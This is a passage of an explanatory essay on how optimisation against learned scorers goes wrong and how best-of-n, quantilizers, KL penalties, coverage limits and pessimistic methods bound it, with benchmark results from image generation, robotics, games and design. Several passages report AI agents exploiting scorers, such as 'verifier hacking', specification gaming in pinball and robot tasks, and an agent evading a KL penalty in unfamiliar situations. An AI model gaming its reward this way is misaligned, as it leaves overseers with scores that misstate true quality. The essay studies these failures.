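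Diffusion planners apply guidance to whole plans. Diffuser, the planner in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022), gradually turns noise into a complete sequence of states and actions. A learned predictor of the return guides each step, so Diffuser samples plans approximately from a distribution proportional to p(plan) × exp(predicted return). The factor p(plan) keeps the plan similar to recorded ones, a constraint missing from planners that only minimise a world model's predicted cost. Strong guidance can weaken this constraint, as it does with pictures.

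More recent work has moved towards milder forms of both ideas. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained more than 6,000 diffusion models for *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* and found that generating plans without guidance and then selecting the best can work better than guided sampling. In late 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence described a robot policy, π*0.6, that conditions on whether an action was better than expected instead of on a total return. The training data contain many actions labelled better than expected, so conditioning on that label never gives the policy an unfamiliar input.

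### Selecting among generated pictures

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, searched for starting noises that lead to better pictures. When a sampler adds no further randomness, the starting noise determines the picture, so their simplest method amounts to best-of-n. They used FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image generator, on 200 prompts, with enough computing per search to generate 96 pictures.

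Three learned scorers selected the pictures. The Aesthetic Score predicts how people would rate a picture's appearance from the picture alone, CLIPScore measures how well the picture matches the prompt, and ImageReward predicts people's overall preferences. A language model from Google graded the results out of 100.

| Scorer used to select | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
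| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Selecting for appearance slightly lowered the match with the prompt, and selecting for the match slightly lowered the appearance. Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking", but every search still raised the grade. They argue that the damage was small because the search doesn't change the generator, so the selected pictures still come from the distribution it learned. This is supported by the limit on best-of-n, which can make any picture at most n times more likely, here 96 times. However, the grader is also a learned model, and in a test of whether pictures followed their prompts exactly, selecting for appearance lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58.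 When an ordinary image classifier selected pictures from a simpler generator, the pictures became much less varied as the search grew.

Later comparisons found similar biases. In *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026), searches with eight different scorers all improved on plain generation, but each search did best on the measure its own scorer used, and combining all eight scorers gave the best average ranking. In *Flash-BoN* (2026), selecting pictures with ImageReward raised the ImageReward score from 0.33 to about 1.22 in the first batch of candidates, after which the score hardly changed. The selected pictures tended towards one narrow style whatever the prompt.

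Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, had people check pictures selected by a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generated the candidates from 398 prompts that asked for particular objects, numbers, colours and positions. A picture counted as correct in the automatic evaluation only if two automatic judges both approved it. By this measure, 41.2 per cent of single pictures were correct, compared with 58.8 per cent of those chosen from 16 and 60.3 per cent of those chosen from 32, so doubling the candidates from 16 to 32 still helped slightly. At least one of the 16 candidates was correct for 75.6 per cent of the prompts, which means the vision-language model missed many good pictures.

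People rated 70.4 per cent of the pictures chosen from sets of 16 as correct. A different vision-language model accepted 34.7 per cent of the pictures they rated wrong. It accepted only 18.8 per cent of the wrong pictures from a version of the generator improved by reinforcement learning and used without any selection. Bhatnagar concludes that the picker tends to select mistakes that such models miss. The search exploited the picker in this sense, but it found pictures with the wrong contents or layout rather than visual noise.

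### Searching a generator's latent space

A latent, such as a diffusion model's starting noise, is the list of numbers that a generator turns into an output. Searching for a good latent instead of a good set of pixels makes it harder to end up with static, because every candidate has to pass through the generator. Two years after the fooling images, *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used gradient ascent on a generator's latent to maximise a classifier's response, and many of the resulting pictures were recognisable and fairly realistic.

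The generator offers only partial protection, because it can also fail on unfamiliar latents. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied DNO, which uses gradients to adjust a diffusion model's noise. When DNO optimised the Aesthetic Score for the prompt "generate an image of a fly", it produced a high-scoring picture without a fly. Rewarding darkness gave almost completely black pictures, and rewarding small file sizes gave nearly blank ones. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) reports that DNO adds unnatural fine-grained noise to pictures as it raises PickScore, another learned model of people's preferences.

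DNO penalises improbable noise, but Zhai and colleagues show that this is not enough, because tiny changes to the noise can produce a very different picture. Their method, MIRA, penalises an estimate of how far the distribution of pictures has moved. MIRA's pictures stayed closer to the generator's usual ones, with a distance score of 0.063, compared with 0.281 for DNO. People preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's in 80.3 per cent of comparisons with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but in only 55.8 per cent with the newer SDXL.

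Even noise that looks highly probable can be unfamiliar to the generator. For noise made of 10,000 independent standard normal numbers, the single most probable point is all zeros. But the length of the noise, the square root of the sum of the squares, is nearly always between 98 and 102, so the generator almost never sees noise close to all zeros, just as the biased coin almost never gives 100 heads. In *Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models*, Willis, Duckworth and colleagues (2025) ran an evolutionary search on the full noise of a diffusion-type model, and the search produced only black pictures.

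Their solution is to combine a few ordinary noises z₁, …, z_K and search only for the weights:

z = w₁z₁ + … + w_K z_K,  with w₁² + … + w_K² = 1

The condition on the weights keeps the combined noise statistically similar to ordinary noise. In one test, the generator received only the prompt "A vehicle", while PickScore rated how well each picture matched a more specific hidden description. With the same number of evaluations, searching over the weights found higher-scoring pictures than best-of-n did. Without the condition, the search did not beat best-of-n.

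Willis and colleagues also used the method to design proteins with 600 amino acids. A design counted as successful if another learned model, AlphaFold2, predicted nearly the same structure for it. After 200 evaluations, a typical run of plain sampling had no successes, compared with seven for a search that combined randomly chosen noises. In both experiments, the search optimised the same measure used to judge success, so the results show that it can find high scores while keeping the noise ordinary, but not how often those scores were wrong.

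### How much selection is safe?

Suppose someone generates 10,000 pictures with a face generator and keeps the five that a face classifier rates highest, which applies about 11 bits of selection pressure. Some writers on AI safety predict that all five will still be faces, even if the classifier is easy to fool, because the generator would almost never produce an adversarial picture.

If the generator produces an adversarial picture with probability 2^−b, the chance of getting at least one in n samples is at most

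n × 2^−b

If it takes b = 30 bits of selection to get an adversarial picture out of the generator, the chance that 10,000 samples include one is about one in 100,000. Even with 8 million samples, or 23 bits of selection, the chance is below 1 per cent. This kind of search is therefore safe up to slightly fewer than b bits.

The difficulty is finding b. To be 95 per cent confident that a batch of 10,000 pictures has less than a 1 per cent chance of containing an adversarial one, a developer would need about 3 million samples without one. They would only have to check the highest-scoring pictures, since an adversarial picture with a low score would never be chosen. But b also depends on the kind of mistake. Static that fools a face classifier might take 100 bits to find, while a convincing mannequin might take seven. In Bhatnagar's experiment, choosing among 16 pictures, or only four bits,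 was enough to favour plausible mistakes.

The argument applies to searches that draw samples and choose among them. Gradient search on a latent can use far more bits in a few steps. For example, reducing the length of a noise vector of 10,000 numbers by a tenth is a small numerical change, but the chance of drawing a vector that short is about one in 2¹⁵⁰. Fifty steps of DNO turned a picture of a white cat almost completely black.

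## How can a policy be improved while it is kept in-distribution?

Choosing the best of n samples from a generator makes no output more than n times as likely as it was before. A similar limit can let a scorer improve a policy without moving it too far from behaviour that people already know to be acceptable. That known behaviour, called the base distribution, usually comes from a record of what people did or from an imitation policy. Methods differ in how they measure distance from the base distribution, and some measures barely increase when a policy adds behaviour that is rare but very bad.

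### Limiting how much more likely anything can become

Let p₀(x) be the probability of an outcome x under the base distribution and π(x) its probability under the new policy. Let c(x) be the harm that x does, which is never negative. If π(x) ≤ k p₀(x) for every x, then

Σ π(x) c(x) ≤ k Σ p₀(x) c(x)

so the new policy's expected cost is at most k times the base's. This density-ratio bound holds for every possible cost c, which means that nobody has to know which outcomes are harmful. They only need to know that the base does little harm on average. *Embedded Agency* compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who picks at random will very probably get a good one, even if they can't vouch for any particular apple.

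### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned the bound into a way of choosing actions. A quantilizer ranks actions by score, keeps those in the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its base probability. Each action it keeps is 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, so k = 1/q.

Suppose one in 1,000 actions drawn from the base distribution does harm of size 1 and the rest do none, so the expected harm is 0.001. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. It reaches 0.1 only if all the harmful actions are in the top 1 per cent, where they would make up a tenth of the actions. If harm is unrelated to the score, the expected harm stays at 0.001. A maximiser's expected harm can be as high as 1, because the one action it chooses may be harmful.

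A quantilizer has the highest average score of any policy that keeps expected cost to at most 1/q times the base policy's, for every possible cost. Because this limit must hold even for a cost that falls on a single action, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. A quantilizer maximises the average score under that cap by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as it allows. Best-of-100 obeys the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, but its choices are at the 99.0th percentile on average, compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer.

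If the base distribution consists of what people would do, a quantilizer rarely does anything that people would find bizarre. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) uses this to answer the objection that an agent looking only for good enough actions might build a maximiser, because that could count as good enough. If people would build a maximiser one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will build one at most one time in 10,000.

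### Choosing the fraction

To keep the expected cost below an acceptable level, one would set q to the base's cost divided by that level, but *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate the base's cost or choose the level. In the example above, if the base's cost is 0.01 rather than 0.001, the bound rises from 0.1 to 1, and every action the quantilizer takes could be harmful. The quantilising agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also has a threshold that someone must set by hand, and the paper lists an agent that adapts its own threshold as an open problem.

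The choice is easier if the scorer's average error on the base's actions is known. Suppose their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the scorer never underrates an action but overrates them by 0.01 on average. A quantilizer's average score is 1 − q/2, and the average overrating of its actions is at most 0.01/q. Its true quality is therefore at least

1 − q/2 − 0.01/q

This guarantee is highest, at about 0.86, when q is about 0.14. It is 0.49 for plain imitation (q = 1), and there is no guarantee at q = 0.01.

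The guarantee also depends on how good the discarded actions were. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides true performance into the score and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part averages at least −m over the demonstrations and never exceeds h, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus

(m + (1 − q)h) / q

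With h = 0 this is the density-ratio bound. Suppose half the demonstrated actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The average is zero, so imitation loses nothing, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep exactly the harmful half and lose 100. MIRI also describes this weakness, which arises when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Carey proves that quantilization has the best guarantee when hidden benefits have an upper limit. If only hidden harms have a limit, either imitation or plain optimisation has the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation has a guarantee.

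He tested this in three simulated tasks where the score was a poor guide to performance. A car had to reach a finishing line but was scored on how far right it was, and a hopping robot had to travel without falling but was scored on how far it leaned forward. In a pinball game, a player could score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Agents trained to maximise the score all did so in the unwanted way. The quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring demonstrations, performed better than these agents on all three tasks.

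The quantilizers were less successful against plain imitation. The one with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation in the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. This is almost the opposite of what the theory suggests, since pinball was the only task where hidden benefits had an upper limit. One likely reason is a shortage of data. The hopping task had 3,835 demonstrations and pinball had 380, so the top 1 per cent of the pinball games was only about four. A quantilizer trained on so few examples will approximate its intended distribution badly, and the guarantee doesn't cover that error.

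### Limits on single steps do not limit whole sequences

If a new policy can make each step at most k times as likely as the base policy does, it can still make a sequence of T steps up to k^T times as likely. The same is true of a search that selects each line of a solution separately. For example, if the base policy presses random digits on a keypad and the new policy can make each press up to ten times as likely, the new policy can enter any eight-digit code with certainty.

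Step limits are enough if harm adds up across steps and no step affects later ones. Total expected harm is then at most k times that of the base policy. But some harm depends on the combination of steps, just as no single key press opens a safe. This is one reason quantilizers that choose each action separately can behave badly in repeated games, a problem MIRI notes in Taylor's results.

Applying the limit to whole plans restores the bound but leaves less room for improvement. Suppose a plan has 100 independent steps, each with a standard normal score. Choosing from the top 1 per cent at every step gives an average score of 2.67 per step, but can make a plan 100¹⁰⁰ times as likely. Choosing from the top 1 per cent of whole plans makes a plan at most 100 times as likely, but the average score falls to 0.27 per step.

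Another option is to limit changes in how often the policy reaches each state. Kwa and colleagues cite Laidlaw and others, who found that penalising changes in action probabilities can be ineffective and proposed penalising changes in state visits instead.

### The KL penalty

Developers of language models usually penalise distance from the base instead of imposing a strict limit. They train the policy to maximise

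average of r(x) under π − b × KL(π‖p₀)

where r(x) is the reward for output x, usually from a reward model, and b sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

π⋆(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/b) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(x) exp(r(x)/b) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives r(x) = b log(π⋆(x)/p₀(x)) + b log Z. Substituting that into the objective turns it into

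b log Z − b × KL(π‖π⋆)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence can't be negative, so the objective is highest when π = π⋆.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as Bayes' rule. The base is the prior, exp(r(x)/b) is the likelihood of the evidence, and π⋆ is the posterior. If r(x) is the log probability that x has some property, b = 1 gives the same result as conditioning a generator on that property. A smaller b raises that probability to a higher power, as a larger guidance weight does in a diffusion model.

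Suppose the base chooses an action 10 per cent of the time, and the action's reward is 1 higher than that of the alternatives. With b = 1, the best policy chooses it 23 per cent of the time, and with b = 0.1, 99.96 per cent. Training hardly improves the policy if b is too large, and the penalty does little to prevent over-optimisation if b is too small. Developers often adjust b during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, which they still have to choose.

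If the rewards lie within a range R, no output can become more than exp(R/b) times as likely. The density-ratio bound therefore applies, but it becomes much weaker as b falls. When R = 1, this factor is at most 2.7 for b = 1 and about 22,000 for b = 0.1.

A small KL divergence alone doesn't limit how many times more likely an output can become, because the divergence is an average over outputs. Suppose the base model produces a particular output one time in a billion, and a policy produces it 1 per cent of the time but otherwise behaves like the base model. That output has become 10 million times as likely, but the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats.

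### Heavy-tailed rewards defeat the penalty

Kwa and colleagues proved that this gap can make a KL penalty useless. If rewards under the base distribution are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy is almost the same as the base, but on rare occasions it produces outputs with enormous rewards.

For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the base policy. A policy can raise its average reward by about 10 or more by getting rewards above 1,000 in 1 per cent of its outputs, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. It can raise the average by at least as much by getting rewards above a million once in 100,000 outputs, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the huge rewards come from the scorer's errors, the policy's true quality is hardly better than the base's. The formula for π⋆ also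 does not apply, because Z is infinite for every positive b and the objective has no maximum.

The penalty works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. If quality and error are both standard normal and the reward is their sum, multiplying the base probabilities by exp(r(x)/b) shifts the average of each from 0 to 1/b. With b = 0.5, the average reward is 4, of which 2 is true quality, and the KL divergence is 4 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that, under such conditions, true quality grows without limit as b approaches zero, provided quality has no upper limit.

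The reward models tested looked light-tailed, and a search for high-scoring nonsense text supports this. If a chatbot produced the best text from that search 1 per cent of the time, its KL divergence from the original version would be 13.35 nats, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. Exploiting the reward model's error in this way would therefore be a poor use of the allowed divergence.

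They also suggest limiting the reward for each output, which rules out the extreme rewards that their proof relies on. Limiting only the policy's average reward wouldn't be enough. Once the average was near the limit, it could rise little further, so the easiest way to improve the objective would be to reduce the KL divergence by making the errors rarer and more extreme. They expect that holding the KL divergence at a fixed target would also often leave true quality near the base's level if errors are heavy-tailed, but they support this with a simple model, not a proof.

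### When the base is only a prediction of trusted behaviour

A KL penalty can also fail to control a sufficiently capable agent when the base is a model's prediction of what a trusted person would do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved this for a Bayesian predictor, which considers many hypotheses about the person and weights them by how well they fit past behaviour. Such a predictor can't confidently rule out behaviour in situations unlike any it has observed.

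Suppose an agent reaches a new kind of situation where the trusted person would never take a certain harmful action. The predictor gives a weight of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that the person would always take it, and the rest to the hypothesis that they never would. Taking the action adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, to the KL divergence. But once the predictor has observed the action, it gives all its weight to the first hypothesis, so repeating the action adds nothing. Even if the agent takes the action 1,000 times, the total is still about 6.9 nats, which is less than the 8.2 nats for the best of 10,000 samples.

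A density-ratio limit wouldn't solve this problem, because the action has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the base. Both kinds of limit measure distance from the prediction, and here the prediction is wrong about the trusted person.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the AI systems of 2024 were too weak to show exactly this failure, but they trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the theory is plausibly relevant in practice. They propose replacing the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Under the new rule, uncertainty about whether the trusted person would take an action counts against that action, so the agent becomes more cautious in unfamiliar situations.

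A base policy can also be too confident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examined policies that predict a continuous action, such as a motor's force, with a mean and a variance. The researchers took a base policy whose average actions achieved 60 per cent of the best possible performance and reduced only its variance. As the variance approached zero, the KL penalty and the size of the training updates exploded, and the new policy learned slowly or not at all. This happened because, when the variance is tiny, even small and possibly useful changes produce an enormous KL divergence. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by d, the divergence is d²/(2σ²), so a difference of 0.1 gives 0.5 nats if σ is 0.1 but 5,000 nats if σ is 0.001.

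### Coverage and pessimism

Coverage describes how well the base represents the outputs that a new policy produces. One way to measure it is

C = Σ π(x)² / p₀(x)

which is the average of π(x)/p₀(x) over the new policy's outputs. C is 1 if the policy is identical to the base and grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that the base rarely produces. (C − 1 is the chi-squared divergence.) C is never larger than the k of the density-ratio bound, and the KL divergence in nats is never larger than ln C.

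C is much more sensitive to rare outputs than the KL divergence is. For the policy that produces a one-in-a-billion output 1 per cent of the time, C is about 100,000.

A small C also limits the effect of a scorer's errors. If e is the root-mean-square error on outputs from the base, the average error on the new policy's outputs is at most

e √C

For a scorer with e = 0.1, the average error is at most 0.2 when C = 4, and at most 1 when C = 100. Developers who can measure e on the base distribution can therefore decide how much average error to accept and limit C accordingly.

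Pessimistic methods use limits like this to guard against the possibility that the scorer overrates unusual outputs. Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed pessimistic alternatives to best-of-n which, under suitable conditions, come with guarantees that don't get worse as the number of samples grows. Wachi and colleagues applied the idea to answers that have passed a safety filter. Their method first limits rewards to a fixed range R and then maximises the average reward minus (b/2)(C − 1). The best policy is

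π(x) = p₀(x) × max(0, (r(x) − λ)/b)

where p₀ now means the distribution of answers that pass the filter, and λ is a threshold chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with a reward below λ have no chance of selection. Above λ, the probability rises in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. No answer becomes more than 1 + R/b times as likely, which is 11 times if the range is 1 and b = 0.1. For the same numbers, the KL penalty allows about 22,000 times.

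Here b sets the optimisation pressure, and extra samples only help the program approximate the intended distribution more accurately. If b is very large, the method chooses almost at random among the accepted answers. If b is very small, it again mostly chooses the answers with the highest rewards.

Wachi and colleagues proved that if a fraction κ of the accepted answers is unsafe, any policy with coverage C has an unsafe share that differs from κ by at most

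√((C − 1) κ (1 − κ))

With κ = 0.01 and C = 5, the unsafe share could therefore be as high as 21 per cent. If no answer is more than five times as likely as before, C is at most 5, but the density-ratio bound gives a tighter limit of 5 per cent.

Staying close to the accepted answers also does not correct the filter's own mistakes, so a fraction κ of the answers is unsafe even with C = 1. Weaker selection is not always safer either. With the Skywork reward model, choosing the best of many accepted answers lowered the unsafe share, so a method that limited selection might lose some of that benefit.

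### Learning from recorded behaviour

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards, with no new trials. A common approach is to learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Training repeatedly moves Q(s, a) towards

reward + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state, the maximum is over all actions a′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives less weight to later rewards.

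The maximum tends to select actions whose Q-values are too high, especially actions that don't occur in the data. Each update then passes the overestimate on to earlier states. If every update adds an error of 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the errors can build up to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. An online agent would discover the mistake by trying the action, but an offline agent can't try it.

Two early methods keep the policy close to the recorded data in different ways. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ, from 2018) trains a generator on the recorded actions, draws several candidates from it, adjusts them slightly and chooses the one with the highest Q. This is close to best-of-n, and the number of candidates and the size of the adjustments determine how tight the constraint is. Conservative Q-learning (CQL, from 2020) changes the value function instead. It adds an adjustable penalty during training that lowers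 Q for actions the policy might choose and raises it for recorded ones. Values can become far too high if these constraints are too weak, but if they are too strong, BCQ does little more than imitate the data and CQL may undervalue actions that would have been improvements.

### Constraining the policy behind a planner

Overestimation can also persist in an agent that keeps collecting data. *TD-M(PC)2* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this in TD-MPC2, a method for controlling simulated robots. TD-MPC2 uses a world model to search for a short sequence of actions. It scores each sequence by adding its predicted rewards to the learned value of the state where it ends, which estimates the rewards that come later.

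The value function estimates the return of a separate policy, which is trained to choose actions with high values. The planner controls the robot, so the data contain only the planner's actions. If the value function overrates an action that the separate policy would choose but the planner wouldn't, the robot may never try that action and the error can persist.

Lin and colleagues measured how far the learned values exceeded the returns that the separate policy actually achieved:

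| Task | Numbers controlling each action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding task | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

Their remedy adds a training term that rewards the separate policy for choosing actions the planner was likely to choose in the past. They left the planner unconstrained because they thought restricting it would worsen exploration. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. It greatly reduced the overestimation in all four tasks and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average performance on a set of humanoid movement tasks. On seven other tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, the average improvement was slight and came mainly from the dog tasks.

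The strength of the constraint made little difference in the two tasks where it was varied. A weight of 0.05 worked about as well as a weight of 1, and so did training the policy purely to imitate the planner. Imitation probably works here because the planner can still find improvements, which then become new examples to imitate. But applying the constraint from the beginning sometimes prevented learning, so the method applies it only after the estimated values pass a small threshold.

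### Searching for strong moves that people would play

Other researchers constrain the search itself. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022), Jacob, Wu and colleagues trained imitation policies on human games, then searched for better moves while penalising KL divergence from human play. For a single decision with fixed value estimates, the best policy has the same form as before, with the search's estimate of each move's value in place of the reward.

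Suppose three moves have these human probabilities and estimated chances of winning:

| Move | Human probability | Estimated chance of winning | Policy with b = 1 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.50 | 59% | 47% | 0.2% |
| B | 39% | 0.55 | 40% | 51% | 21% |
| C | 1% | 0.60 | 1% | 2% | 79% |

With b = 1, the search hardly affects the choice. With b = 0.1, it favours the better of the two common moves and still rarely plays the unusual one. With b = 0.01, it usually plays the unusual move, which people almost never choose, and this is a mistake if the estimate of 0.60 is wrong.

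Jacob and colleagues found that in chess and Go, this kind of search played better than the imitation policy and predicted human moves more accurately. Strong human players think ahead, so a moderate amount of search can correct mistakes that the imitation policy makes but those players wouldn't. In a version of the board game Diplomacy without messages between players, the search predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation policy and played much better.

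Human-like play is especially useful in Diplomacy, where seven players compete but need one another's cooperation. An agent trained only against copies of itself can develop habits that people don't understand or respond to well. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) used the same kind of penalty in both training and search. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of the agent averaged higher scores than every other participant who played more than two games.

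## Which approach works better when designs are built and measured?

A laboratory that wants a better enzyme or superconductor often has records of earlier designs and how well each performed, but can build only a few new ones. Offline model-based optimisation means proposing better designs from these records alone, without new measurements along the way. If f(x) is the true value of a design x, the laboratory has measured f for the recorded designs and wants the x that maximises f.

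A model can learn from recorded designs to produce one better than any of them. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the function f(a, b) = −a² − b². Suppose the records include (0, 3) and (3, 0), which both score −9. A model that learns how a and b each affect the score can combine a = 0 from the first design with b = 0 from the second to produce (0, 0), which scores 0.

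However, changing a recorded design usually makes it worse. On several tasks, designs drawn at random generally scored below the best recorded one, and slightly turning one leg of a simulated robot could ruin its performance. A method has to propose designs outside the data to improve on it, but the further those designs are from the data, the less reliable any model learned from it becomes.

### Three ways to propose a design

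The simplest method trains a predictor f̂ on the records, then runs gradient ascent on it from a good recorded design.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, keep the ascent but make the predictor pessimistic. During training, they repeatedly run 50 steps of ascent from recorded designs to see where a search would end up, then lower the predictions there. The predictor of a conservative objective model (COM) minimises

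½ E_D[ (f̂(x) − y)² ] + α ( E_μ[ f̂(x) ] − E_D[ f̂(x) ] )

where y is the measured value, E_D is the average over recorded designs, E_μ is the average over the designs that ascent reaches, and α sets the strength of the pessimism. The last term raises predictions for recorded designs, so that the model doesn't underrate everything. The final search also takes 50 steps, which keeps it in the region where training made the predictor pessimistic. The paper proves, under assumptions about how smoothly f and f̂ vary, that with a large enough α the predictions for the designs that ascent reaches don't exceed their true values on average.

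Nobody measures those designs, so training lowers the predictions for good and bad ones alike. If α is too large, the search can't leave the data. The researchers set α indirectly, by limiting the difference between the two averages in the brackets to a fixed amount. This in effect caps the improvement that the model can predict.

Other methods use a generator and condition it on a high value. Conditioning by adaptive sampling (CbAS), which Brookes and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a generator p₀ on the recorded designs. It then alternates between drawing samples from the current generator p_t and retraining the generator on them, with each sample weighted by

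( p₀(x) / p_t(x) ) × P( f(x) ≥ threshold )

A separate predictor supplies the probability that a design reaches the threshold. If the current generator produces a design 100 times as often as the original did, the method divides that design's weight by 100. With perfect training, the generator therefore matches the original distribution conditioned on reaching the threshold, however many rounds the method runs. An "autofocused" version also retrains the predictor, giving more weight to recorded designs that resemble what the generator now produces.

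Kumar and Levine's model inversion networks (MINs) learn the reverse of a predictor: they take a desired value and random noise, and produce a design that should have that value. Diffusion models can do this too. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses classifier-free guidance and is given the highest value in the records as its target.

### Plain ascent holds its own on benchmarks

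*Design-Bench* compares these methods on eight tasks. Every method gets the same records and proposes 128 designs, and the benchmark reports the score of the best one, averaged over eight runs. The scores are normalised differently for each task, so they can be compared only within a row. "Ensemble ascent" maximises the average prediction of five models.

| Task | Best recorded design | Plain ascent | Ensemble ascent | COM | CbAS | MIN |
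|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| DNA, 10 letters | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Drug molecule | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Image classifier's architecture | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Superconductor | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | – |
| Body of the Ant robot | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.88 | – |
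| Body of the D'Kitty robot | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.89 | – |
| Hopping robot's controller | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 2.06 | 0.14 | 0.42 |

(The table omits three MIN scores because the published ones are identical to those for ensemble ascent, down to the standard deviations. This is probably a copying error, since the average that the 2021 paper gives for MINs requires these three scores to add up to about 2.3, and the published ones add up to 1.8.)

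Plain ascent improved on the best recorded design in four tasks and fell short in the other four, most of all for the drug molecule and the Ant robot. It scored higher than CbAS on four tasks and lower on four. Earlier papers had reported poor results for plain ascent, and Trabucco and colleagues attribute the improvement to rescaling the inputs and outputs and adjusting the step size to the number of variables. Starting from the 128 best recorded designs probably also helped, since 200 steps from a good design are less likely to produce an absurd one than a search that starts from noise. The results were sensitive to the rescaling and the number of steps, which a laboratory would have to choose without seeing any true scores.

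The generators failed worst on the hopping robot, where a design is the 5,126 numbers in its neural network controller. The records contain only 3,200 such controllers, which is very little data for learning what a good one looks like. A predictor has an easier task, because it only needs to learn which changes raise the score.

COMs were the only method in the table to beat the best recorded design on all eight tasks. In the seven-task 2021 comparison, they averaged 0.985, against 0.852 for ensemble ascent. All of that lead comes from the Ant and hopping robots, and ensemble ascent was slightly ahead on the other five tasks combined. COMs also kept their high scores when the search ran for more steps, whereas plain ascent was less stable. Pessimism therefore seems most useful as protection against bad failures, and it can give worse results where plain ascent already works, as with the superconductor.

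### What the benchmarks leave out

Because only the best of 128 designs counts, a method can score well even if nearly everything it proposes is useless. If each design has an independent 2 per cent chance of being good, the chance that at least one of 128 is good is

1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 0.92

This is reasonable for a laboratory that can test 128 designs, but it says little about how often the predictor was wrong.

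Some of the "true" scores also come from learned models. For the superconductor and drug-molecule tasks, the benchmark uses a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees. Its ranking of superconductors held back from training had a correlation of 0.92 with the measured ranking. That figure reflects accuracy on ordinary examples, whereas the benchmark applies the model to designs found by search. Kim and colleagues warn that such scoring models can be manipulated. They also consider the DNA tasks too easy to distinguish good methods from simple ones, since the laboratory data cover every possible sequence of eight or ten letters and plain ascent does well.

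Their review shows that newer methods often combine a predictor with a generator. One runs gradient ascent on a design, then adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, which pulls the design back towards realistic ones. Another group, generative flow networks, samples designs in proportion to their predicted value, so a single overrated design can't displace all the others. The reviewers also complain that benchmarks rarely show whether a gain comes from a better predictor, a better search or chance.

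### Hallucinated proteins

Protein design offers a stricter test because laboratories can make the designs and measure what they do. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds, that folds into a shape that largely determines its function. A structure predictor is a learned model that predicts this shape from the amino acid sequence and gives a measure of its confidence. The best known is DeepMind's AlphaFold2.

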